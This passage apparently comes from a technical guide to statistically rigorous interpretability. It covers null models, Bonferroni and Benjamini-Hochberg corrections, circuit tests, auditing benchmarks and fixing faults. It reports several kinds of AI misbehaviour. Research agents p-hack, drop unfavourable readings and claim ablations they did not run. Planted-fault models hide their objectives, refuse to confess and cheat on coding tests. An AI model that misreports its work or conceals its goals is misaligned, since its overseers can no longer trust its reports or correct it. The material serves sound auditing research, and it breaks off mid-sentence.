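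The experiment shows that the probe's accuracy, though well above chance, is not evidence that BERT computes sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the trained model's lead over the random ones grew in the later layers, and a test can fail to find a difference that exists.

The second experiment tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The probes on the trained model scored above the null only in the middle layers, and even there by much less than they scored above guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings (the numbers a model looks up for each token before the first layer) and remains after a pass through random layers.

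In a third experiment, the researchers kept the embeddings of the small model Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers after them. A probe then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the random layers. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, so in this case the trained layers contributed to the result.

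The right null model depends on what the engineer wants to rule out:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among the prompts | Is there any relation between the activations and the label? |
| All weights random | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Embeddings kept, later layers random | Did the layers add anything to what the embeddings contained? |
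| One block of layers random | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations at one layer randomly rotated | Do individual neurons matter, or only the layer as a whole? |
| Checkpoint from earlier in training | Was the result already there at that stage? |

A badly chosen comparison makes the test worthless. For example, a linear probe trained on rotated activations does just as well, because training can rotate its weights to match, so rotating the activations doesn't test the probe. Random weights are no use for testing the engineer's main claim, because a network with random weights writes gibberish and never accepts a wrong bill, which leaves no fault for the latent to cause. She should instead intervene on random latents in the real model that are about as active as hers, and count how often this changes the chatbot's answers as much as intervening on hers does.

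### Correcting for the number of candidates

The engineer's latent came first out of 100. If none of the 100 had any effect and she tested each at the 5% level, about five would still pass, and the chance of at least one passing would be over 99% if the tests were independent. The division described earlier, known as the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold to 0.0005. The smallest p-value a Monte Carlo test with $B$ null draws can produce is $1/(B+1)$, so she needs at least 1,999 draws to reach that threshold. With 100 draws, no latent could pass, however strong its effect.

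The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last position $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05,$$

then accepts the first $k$ findings. Say that 20 of the 100 latents beat all of their 100 null draws, so that each has $p \approx 0.0099$. At position 20 the threshold is $0.05 \times 20/100 = 0.01$, and all 20 pass. Bonferroni would have rejected every one of them.

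Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni. Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted findings below 5%, or about one of the 20 latents here. Its usual guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which may not hold for latents with overlapping directions. Benjamini-Hochberg is sensible for drawing up a shortlist, but Bonferroni is the better choice for an engineer who is about to change a product because of a single latent.

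If she only cares about the top-ranked latent, she needs far fewer null draws, provided she repeats the whole search in each one. For each draw, she randomly swaps the labels "good" and "bad" within her pairs of completions, reruns the ranking and records only the top score. She then compares her latent's score with these top scores. Each is the highest of 100, as her latent's score was, so the comparison accounts for the search and 20 draws are enough again.

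Null models are still needed after correcting for multiple tests. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a correction removes the many weak correlations in a random BERT. It doesn't remove the sentiment probe results, because the probes' accuracy is far above chance and looks unremarkable only when compared with that of random networks.

### When an agent does the searching

The engineer can only correct for tests she knows about, and knowing about all of them is becoming harder as AI agents take over the experiments. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents for the company's own interpretability research. An agent can try hundreds of latents, metrics and prompt sets in an afternoon and report the one that worked. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, counts this as p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant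 result) whether or not the agent describes it that way, and notes that typical pipelines don't record the discarded comparisons.

Agents don't reliably avoid cherry-picking results, either. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes simulations and applications in which leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent used to analyse product experiments sometimes recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days.

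Reading the final report is a weak safeguard. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs, yet 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by AI and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. The data came from fields such as political science and public health, so the figures may not apply to interpretability. But *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes interpretability agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not.

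So the engineer should count tests from a log of the code that ran, not from the agent's summary. However, an agent can repeat its entire search on shuffled data with less effort than a human analyst, and the comparison of top scores requires this repetition.

### Intervening, repeating and predicting

So far the engineer has only shown that her latent stands out. To test the causal claim, she takes the conversations she set aside and changes the latent's value while the model answers. She should try several strengths, such as moving the latent halfway to its average, all the way to its average, and up to the highest value it reaches in ordinary use. If the claim is right, the model should accept fewer wrong amounts as she turns the latent down and more as she turns it up, though the effect may level off. If nothing changes until she pushes the latent far beyond its usual range, she has evidence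 that the latent can control the behavior, but not that the model ordinarily uses it that way.

She also has to check for side effects, most importantly on customers who are right about their bill, because the change could stop the chatbot from accepting wrong amounts by making it contradict everyone. She should compare its answers to these customers before and after the change, and do the same for ordinary questions and conversations about other subjects.

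Next she repeats the experiment with other random seeds and paraphrased complaints. If she has the resources, she also trains a second SAE. Its latents will be numbered differently and perhaps have slightly different meanings, so she should look for one that plays the same role. She can bootstrap the size of the effect by drawing conversations at random from her test set, with replacement, until she has as many as before, then recomputing the effect, and doing this a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which conversations are in the set. This takes little computation because she can reuse the answers she has already graded.

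Finally, she predicts the result of a test she hasn't run, choosing one that would turn out differently if a rival explanation were true. The main rival explanation is that the latent makes the model more agreeable in general and has little to do with upset customers. To test this, she could rewrite the complaints so that the customer states the same wrong amount calmly. If her claim is right, resetting the latent should lower the upset customers' success rate towards that of the calm ones, whose rate should stay about the same. If both rates fall by the same amount, the rival explanation is better, and suppressing the latent would probably change the chatbot's manner with everybody.

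### Testing a whole circuit

Claiming to have found a circuit is more ambitious, because it means that these components perform the task and the rest of the network doesn't. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned this claim into three strict tests. It describes a network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another, and a circuit as a subset of those edges.

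The first test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equivalent. If they are, each should score higher than the other on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The test measures how often one scores higher but not by how much, so a circuit that is always slightly worse would fail.

The second is independence. If the circuit does all of the model's computation for the task, then the network left after knocking it out should have a score on each prompt that is unrelated to the full model's score on that prompt.

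The third is minimality, which means that the circuit has no unnecessary edges. To estimate how much change removing a useless edge causes, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed were useless, and removed an edge from each. An edge of the circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than removing an edge from a random path. Since they tested many edges per circuit, they applied a Bonferroni correction.

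The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks that other researchers had made by compiling a program into weights, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
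| Docstring (next variable name in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object (which of two people received something) | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (a war that began in 1973 ends in a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits that did best are from toy models. The greater-than and indirect-object circuits, which failed every test, are from GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit and a fifth from the indirect-object circuit with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model.

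Passing the equivalence or independence test means less than passing the Monte Carlo test. The Monte Carlo test's null hypothesis is that the finding is nothing special, so a low p-value supports the finding. The other two tests start from the null hypothesis that the circuit is perfect, and a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. With few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a real defect.

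They also made two easier tests, in which a circuit only has to do better than 90% of random ones. All four discovered circuits did well on the test of how closely they match the model. The two from GPT-2 Small even beat random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. So the circuits do capture something, though they aren't the complete and minimal mechanisms that the word "circuit" suggests.

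The other lenient test compares the damage from knocking out the circuit with the damage from knocking out a random one. Strangely, for both GPT-2 Small circuits, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, such as one with a different year, but not when they set the activations to zero. An engineer who reports that removing a circuit destroys a behaviour should therefore say what she replaced the activations with, and preferably try more than one replacement.

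### Watching results as they arrive

Most people check a result early, after say 100 prompts, and stop if it looks good, rather than committing to 2,000 prompts and looking only at the end. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for one look at a sample size fixed beforehand. Someone who looks 20 times and stops when the result looks best has had 20 chances to be misled.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes a way to keep looking. The tester first declares which prompts and interventions the claim covers and how each trial will be scored from 0 to 1. The score might be the share of the original behaviour that returns when she patches a circuit into a run on an altered prompt. She wants to know the true average of this score.

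For a single planned look after $n$ trials, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, say 0.05. To allow a look after every trial, Asiaee divides this chance among all the looks. The $n$th look gets $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to exactly $\delta$, however long the experiment runs. After 1,000 trials the interval is about ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 for one planned look. That is the cost of being allowed to stop at any time.

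A second version, based on betting, needs considerably fewer scores. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets against $m$. If $m$ is correct, the game is fair, and his chance of ever multiplying his money by 20 is at most 5%, so the method discards $m$ if he does. When the scores vary little, bets against wrong values reach that threshold quickly, and the interval of remaining values shrinks fast.

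Asiaee tried both versions on circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The betting version needed 102 prompts to certify that the 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour on average, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,875. In a separate test on a small image network, he checked the interval after every 10 trials and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting interval still contained the true average in 96.6% of 500 such runs.

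The certificate doesn't identify which heads make up the mechanism, though. The 3-head circuit also restored at least 90% of the behaviour, and 110 prompts were enough to certify it. In the image network, certification also depended on how many units Asiaee swapped. He kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, chosen at random, and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping in values from other images. When he swapped each unit with a probability of 10%, the two networks agreed 95% of the time, which was enough to certify 90% agreement. When he swapped half of the units, agreement fell to 52%, and he couldn't certify any of the reduced networks, even those whose units he had chosen more carefully.

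A certificate is therefore valid only for the strength of intervention that the tester declared, and a null model may well receive one too. Asiaee says that the method estimates a quantity reliably but doesn't establish that the quantity identifies the right mechanism. The method also doesn't correct for multiple comparisons automatically, so a tester who compares $K$ circuits has to give each one an error budget of $\delta/K$ or say that the interval for the best one is optimistic.

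### Proposed reporting standards

A customer who buys a diagnosis from an interpretability company usually can't repeat these tests and has to rely on what the company reports. Two papers from 2026 propose standards for such reports, each motivated by a different problem.

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) discusses the assumptions behind interpretability findings. Inferring from a patching experiment that a model uses a certain pathway assumes, among other things, that the patch didn't activate a dormant one. Blaming an SAE latent for a behavior assumes that the SAE's dictionary corresponds to the model's own features. Such assumptions can be false, and Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

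They want every paper to say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. They also want the main text to list the assumptions in a numbered section, explain how one could test each assumption or what would count against it, and discuss what happens to the conclusion if it fails. Economists already work in much this way, so when they disagree about whether an assumption holds, they know which assumption is in dispute.

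To show that this is needed, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In eight of the ten, a score such as faithfulness fully or partly replaced the missing assumptions. The other two were about how such scores can mislead. In a larger survey, two people separately classified each of 30 papers. They again found no dedicated section, and a score replaced the assumptions in 19 to 26 of the papers, depending on how the classifiers' disagreements are settled.

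This evidence is weaker than it looks. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, and a single person classified them. For the larger survey, the two readers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on how fully papers disclosed their assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the counts depend on the coding rules and aren't estimates for the whole field. The survey by Joshi and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and evidence, but it relied on language models for the classification. A check of 43 of its 186 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

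In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on whether outsiders can check an experiment. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that nobody could have compared them directly because their methods differed. Their example guidelines are familiar by now: running the method on null baselines, testing on held-out data, using several distributions of prompts, and reporting failures. They add a new proposal for developing and enforcing such guidelines through a public platform. Researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results there at any time, and the practices that prove useful would become guidelines for auditors.

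For debugging, the second proposal would probably catch more mistakes, because an auditor who runs the method on a random network may discover that a company is wrong even when it has disclosed all of its assumptions. But disclosure takes almost no effort, and it shows the auditor where to look. Both proposals could also become a formality. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

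Neither is an established standard. Lin and Liu are asking the major machine-learning conferences to add disclosure to their submission checklists. Lan and colleagues write that the field has no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to auditing, and that their own system should be tested and refined in practice before anyone trusts it.

### Cost and exploration

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the checks take little compute, in answer to some researchers' objection that they make interpretability too slow. Shuffling labels or rotating activations takes one run of the model or less, and 20 null draws are enough for a single test. This is true for probes, but SAEs need more compute. An engineer who wants to know what an SAE would find in a random network has to train a new SAE on that network, and 20 random networks need 20 SAEs. Few companies will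 pay for that when the dictionary has millions of latents, so in practice she will have to make do with random latents and shuffled labels.

Lin and Liu also face the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that their rules apply only to papers that make causal claims, and that everyone else can describe what they found without causal language. This answer works for a research paper but not for the engineer with the billing chatbot. When she suppresses a latent to stop a fault, she relies on a causal claim, whatever words she uses.

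Someone who is only browsing latents for ideas doesn't need a p-value for each one, and requiring one might keep her from ever looking at the odd ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. The exemption ends when somebody wants to act on a hypothesis, and how much testing it then needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The engineer might skip the second SAE if she can undo her change in a minute and has a good regression test, but she shouldn't if her company is about to retrain the model because of her finding. Before she acts on a finding, she can explore the first half of her conversations as much as she likes, provided that she leaves the second half alone. Once she has tested a claim on the second half and revised it because of the result, she needs new conversations to test the revision.

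## Measuring how often a tool is wrong

Suppose the engineer with the billing chatbot completes all seven steps and her finding holds up. She now has good evidence that one latent contributes to one fault in one model, but she has learned little about how reliable latent attribution is in general. The next time she uses it, she will want to know how often its top-ranked latent is a real cause. She can't estimate that from one success, just as a doctor who confirms one diagnosis by surgery hasn't measured the accuracy of the blood test that suggested it.

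To measure a tool's error rate, researchers have to test it on many models whose faults are already known. The true causes of natural faults are usually unknown, so researchers plant faults themselves. They might train a model to flatter its users or favour one country's interests, then give it to an investigator who doesn't know what they did. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

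### Hits and false alarms

Here is an invented trial of a tool on 100 models, half of which have a planted fault:

| | Tool reports a fault | Tool reports no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault planted | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No fault planted | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The tool's sensitivity, the share of real faults it detects, is 80% (40 of 50). Its false positive rate, the share of fault-free models in which it reports a fault, is 30% (15 of 50). Together, these rates determine how much a positive result should change anyone's belief that a model is faulty.

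Researchers tend to leave out the second row. Without it, a tool that reports a fault in every model would look perfect, with a sensitivity of 100%. The fault-free models also need the same kind of fine-tuning as the faulty ones, but on harmless data. If they were just the original model, a tool could score well by detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned.

Errors are harder to count in a real investigation, because the answer is usually a description such as "it flatters people". If the planted fault was a bias against regulation, an investigator who reports flattery has missed the fault and also raised a false alarm. Testing on 50 models also gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If 40 of the 50 faults are detected, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

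### Planted bugs, trojans and compiled programs

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods on image-recognition models in which they had planted bugs. The methods could reveal that a model relied on the background of a picture, but they could not reliably reveal mislabelled training examples. People who were shown the explanations mostly ignored them and judged the models by their predictions. In 2022, the same group studied a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what false clue the model has learned. The methods did poorly, especially with clues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur. Some also indicated that a model depended on a false clue when it didn't, which is a false positive as the table defines it.

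Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 saliency methods on image models with trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model give a wrong answer chosen by whoever planted them. The methods often failed to point to the trigger, even in pictures that contained it.

These studies establish what the fault is, but not which components produce it. In networks compiled from a program, like the two in Shi and colleagues' tests, the responsible components are also known, so a proposed circuit can be marked right or wrong. Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler for making such networks, in 2023. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones.

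The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods on trained models, mostly by how well their results account for the model's behaviour. Attribution did well at finding circuits, as did methods that learn which connections to keep. Trained directions did best at finding where a model represents a given variable, while SAE latents did no better than single neurons. But several circuits may fit a trained model's behaviour equally well, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right one.

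### Anthropic's blind audit

The best-known test with human investigators is a 2025 exercise at Anthropic by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things that reward models score highly by mistake. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes, for example giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the mistakes and to conceal the objective. The model also exploited other mistakes described in the documents, although it had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

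Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that the first three teams detected the objective and the fourth did not.

The teams used SAEs alongside other techniques, such as searching the training data and trying to trick the model into revealing its objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active latents helped the teams identify the objective. But we can't tell from the exercise how much access to the model's internals helped and how much access to the data did, because the successful teams had both and the unsuccessful team had neither. For example, a latent about reward models might suggest what to search for in the data, and the search would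 then turn up documents that describe the mistakes outright. The exercise would have been more informative with one team that had the weights but no data and another that had the data but no weights.

The exercise also used only one faulty model and no fault-free one, so it provides very little evidence about sensitivity and none about false positives. The same people can't repeat it because they now know the answer. Later studies therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each run with no memory of the last.

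### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, are visible in ordinary answers, while others, such as giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, appear only in particular circumstances. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the one that also penalised confessions was more effective.

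The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. These are some of the success rates over all 56 models:

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many inputs at once | 58.0% |
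| Writing the user's messages, many inputs at once | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, many inputs at once | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent gets all the results at once. This seems to explain their advantage, because the same techniques did not help the agent when it had to write the inputs itself.

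White-box tools helped only with the easier models. The five tested were two kinds of steering, SAEs, an activation reader, and the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and lists the words it makes most likely. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models trained on documents and 3.8 on models trained on demonstrations. On that last group, which was the hardest, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

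Interpretability tools did help with some models, although the averages don't show it. In one document-trained model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents about regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy. It found the bias in 14 runs with the activation reader, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

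These figures are sensitivities, and they are generous because the agent had ten guesses. If each guess had a 5% chance of being right by luck, at least one of the ten would be right about 40% of the time. The comparison between tools is still fair, since every agent had ten guesses, but 58% is not the chance that a given diagnosis is correct. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. The original Llama also has quirks, so some of the "wrong" guesses may be true. Although each tool had 896 runs, these covered only 14 behaviours, and that smaller number matters most for judging how well a tool would work on a new behaviour.

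### Why a good signal may not help

Many of the tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three ways it arises.

A tool may fail to help because agents don't use it. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue raw text, it never did. A tool can also distract agents, leaving them worse off than with no tool. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agents spent their time investigating those confessions.

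The third is that it is much easier to recognise evidence of a known fault than to work out an unknown fault from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fit only the tests. Its SAE latents included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which anyone who knew about the cheating would see as relevant. The agents asked some general questions about puzzles and code and moved on. So when a researcher points out the revealing latent after the fault is known, the demonstration exaggerates how useful the tool would have been for finding the fault.

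A more basic problem, also seen with probes, is that a tool may show what a model represents but not what it uses. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a rule might be to buy a car only if two or three of its ten listed attributes have certain values. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's other decisions.

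Some of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. This is important because a tool might seem useful only because nobody has asked the model for its reasons. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output $W$ provides about the model's decision $Y$ on a new input $X$, beyond what the agent has from the observed decisions $D$ and the model's explanation $V$. If $V$ is a complete and accurate account of the model's rule, $I$ is zero, and even a perfect tool can't improve the prediction.

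The percentages of correct predictions were:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (a form of attribution) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

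Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful. When they weren't, relevance patching worked best, but it gained only about four or five points, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. The other white-box tools made no reliable difference.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues scored how strongly each tool's output pointed to each attribute, such as a car's colour. Whether an attribute was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2% in scores from the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which attribute it was, so the logit lens might rank colour highly even in models that didn't use it. Scores from SAE latents separated attributes in the rule from the rest no better than chance.

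Without explanations, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right attributes from about 62 to 78 out of 100, but its predictions improved by less than 5 points. To predict well, the agent also needed the exact thresholds, such as how much horsepower is enough, which relevance patching didn't supply.

### Whether the benchmarks are stable

An engineer choosing an SAE will probably look at published scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection. He first ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of an evaluation's five scores, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about $3.93\,s$ on that evaluation before the difference is convincing.

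How much two SAEs' scores must differ before a single comparison can be trusted depends on the evaluation. The most stable evaluation, which uses the 113 classification tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues, needs a difference of less than 0.01 on a score of 0.80. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one concept, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms that probe more than the probes for similar concepts. When it removes 50 latents, it can need a difference of 0.083 on a score of 0.094, which means one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the other.

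Chanin also checked whether the scores measure quality. He trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, and built a perfect SAE from the correct answers for the 4,096 most common. On the Spurious Correlation Removal evaluation, which usually removes 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. When 500 latents were removed, better SAEs tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64. Scores on a second evaluation, Targeted Probe Perturbation, were unrelated at its usual setting to how well an SAE had recovered the true features. On a real language model, both scores fell as training went on if 500 latents were removed. Chanin recommends that people stop using both evaluations.

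Even the best evaluation, the one with 113 tasks, is better at separating very different SAEs than similar ones. Chanin trained four slight variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences clearly larger than the noise. On several of the others, a different variant scored highest in each round of training. An engineer who picks the top SAE from a table of close competitors may well be picking one that scored highest by chance. One limit of Chanin's study is that he couldn't check the scores for latents' labels against the truth, because artificial activations have no text to label.

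### Are planted faults easier to find?

The main objection to all of these trials is that a planted fault may not resemble a natural one. Researchers usually plant a fault by fine-tuning a finished model on a lot of text about one subject, which can leave obvious traces. In one popular test, a model has learned to give clues about a secret word without saying it. An activation reader can find the word by looking for an active concept that nothing in the conversation mentions. But if the engineer's chatbot accepts wrong bills because of some detail in the customer's message, there is no out-of-place concept to find.

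Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects its detection. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Within each quirk, they adjusted the training to make most of the models show it about equally often, so differences in detection should not simply reflect the quirk's strength. An activation reader still did far better on some models than on others. When the quirk was mixed into the preference data of a model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a fault would arise naturally, the reader was right 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for all the directly trained models.

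They also trained new models on the answers of the quirky ones. The activation reader identified the quirk in only 16.3% of cases, perhaps because the new models had learned from fairly ordinary answers and never saw the odd training texts. Diluting the training data with unrelated text, a commonly recommended remedy, was unreliable. Of eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. All of these models have about a billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for large ones.

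This is strong evidence that tests on models made with one training recipe can't establish a tool's error rate, and AuditBench's results vary with the training method in much the same way. Zhong and colleagues argue that planted-fault tests still give a lower bound on the difficulty of real auditing, which would make a failure more informative than a success. A tool that fails on a simple rule deliberately trained into a small model is unlikely to succeed on something subtler.

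But planting a fault can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found them damaged. The models scored 86% as high as the original in general conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace then planted the same rules with a gentler method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The more this restored a model's general abilities, the more the logit lens tended to improve at recovering the rule. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens also did better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but they weaken the lower-bound argument, because the damage may have caused some of the logit lens's failures in *Pando*.

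Their remedy is to check planted-fault models before using them. Besides showing the fault, a model should keep its knowledge and conversational ability, and its reasoning and activations should look normal on unrelated prompts. If it fails, one can average its weights $W_1$ with those of the original model $W_0$:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1.$$

Lowering $q$ from 1 towards 0 restores the original's abilities but weakens the fault, so the researcher looks for a value that keeps enough of both.

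The alternative is to use faults that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an agent search models' answers to real users' prompts for unexpected behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The agent attributed the error to the model relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

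The researchers used such experiments to make claims of the form "this edit would change the behaviour". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. An investigator who believes every plausible cause will get the false claims wrong, so these claims serve the same purpose as fault-free models. They are also hard to dismiss, because the first agent had thought each idea worth testing.

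A second agent then judged the claims, either from the conversation alone or with an SAE or one of two activation readers. None of the three tools improved its judgement. The result was the same for two models under study and with investigators from three companies, and it didn't change after a night of automated attempts to improve the tools' prompts and settings. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One activation reader's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. *Pando* had found a similar gap in its models between what a tool reports about the input and what determines the output.

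Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered four published cases in which an activation reader had helped explain a model's behaviour. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data included translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour, without access to the activations. An engineer might reasonably ask a language model for ideas before using an activation reader, though she would still have to confirm any guess.

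The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes making such tools useful to agents as an open challenge. But the natural test doesn't cover every tool. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because an agent that can intervene could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. They also didn't test attribution, the one white-box method that helped in *Pando*. And they could only include behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain. Developers most need internal evidence when no such edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

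## Turning a diagnosis into a fix

The engineer with the billing chatbot has good evidence that her latent contributes to the fault, but she still has to choose where to repair it. She could change the data or the reward and train the model again, steer it during training, or reward it based on a probe's readings of its activations. She could also edit the finished model's weights, steer it as it runs, or leave it unchanged and use a probe to detect the fault. Later repairs usually take less work and are easier to undo, but they are also more likely to leave the cause in the model.

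### Changing the data or the reward

This repair needs evidence about training, and a latent only suggests where to look. If the chatbot learned from call-centre transcripts, the engineer can list the ones that most activate her latent, and she may find staff giving in to angry callers. To confirm that these transcripts cause the fault, she has to train a copy of the model without them. OpenAI removed the goblin reward without reporting such an experiment.

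Retraining takes time and money, and she can only do it if she has the data. The filter may also remove too little or too much. Some of the angry callers were right, and a chatbot trained without any justified complaints may learn to reject every complaint.

Directions in the activations can help to sort the data before training. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, computed difference-in-means directions for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, by contrasting instructions that encouraged a trait with instructions that discouraged it. To screen a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, they compared $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given on its own:

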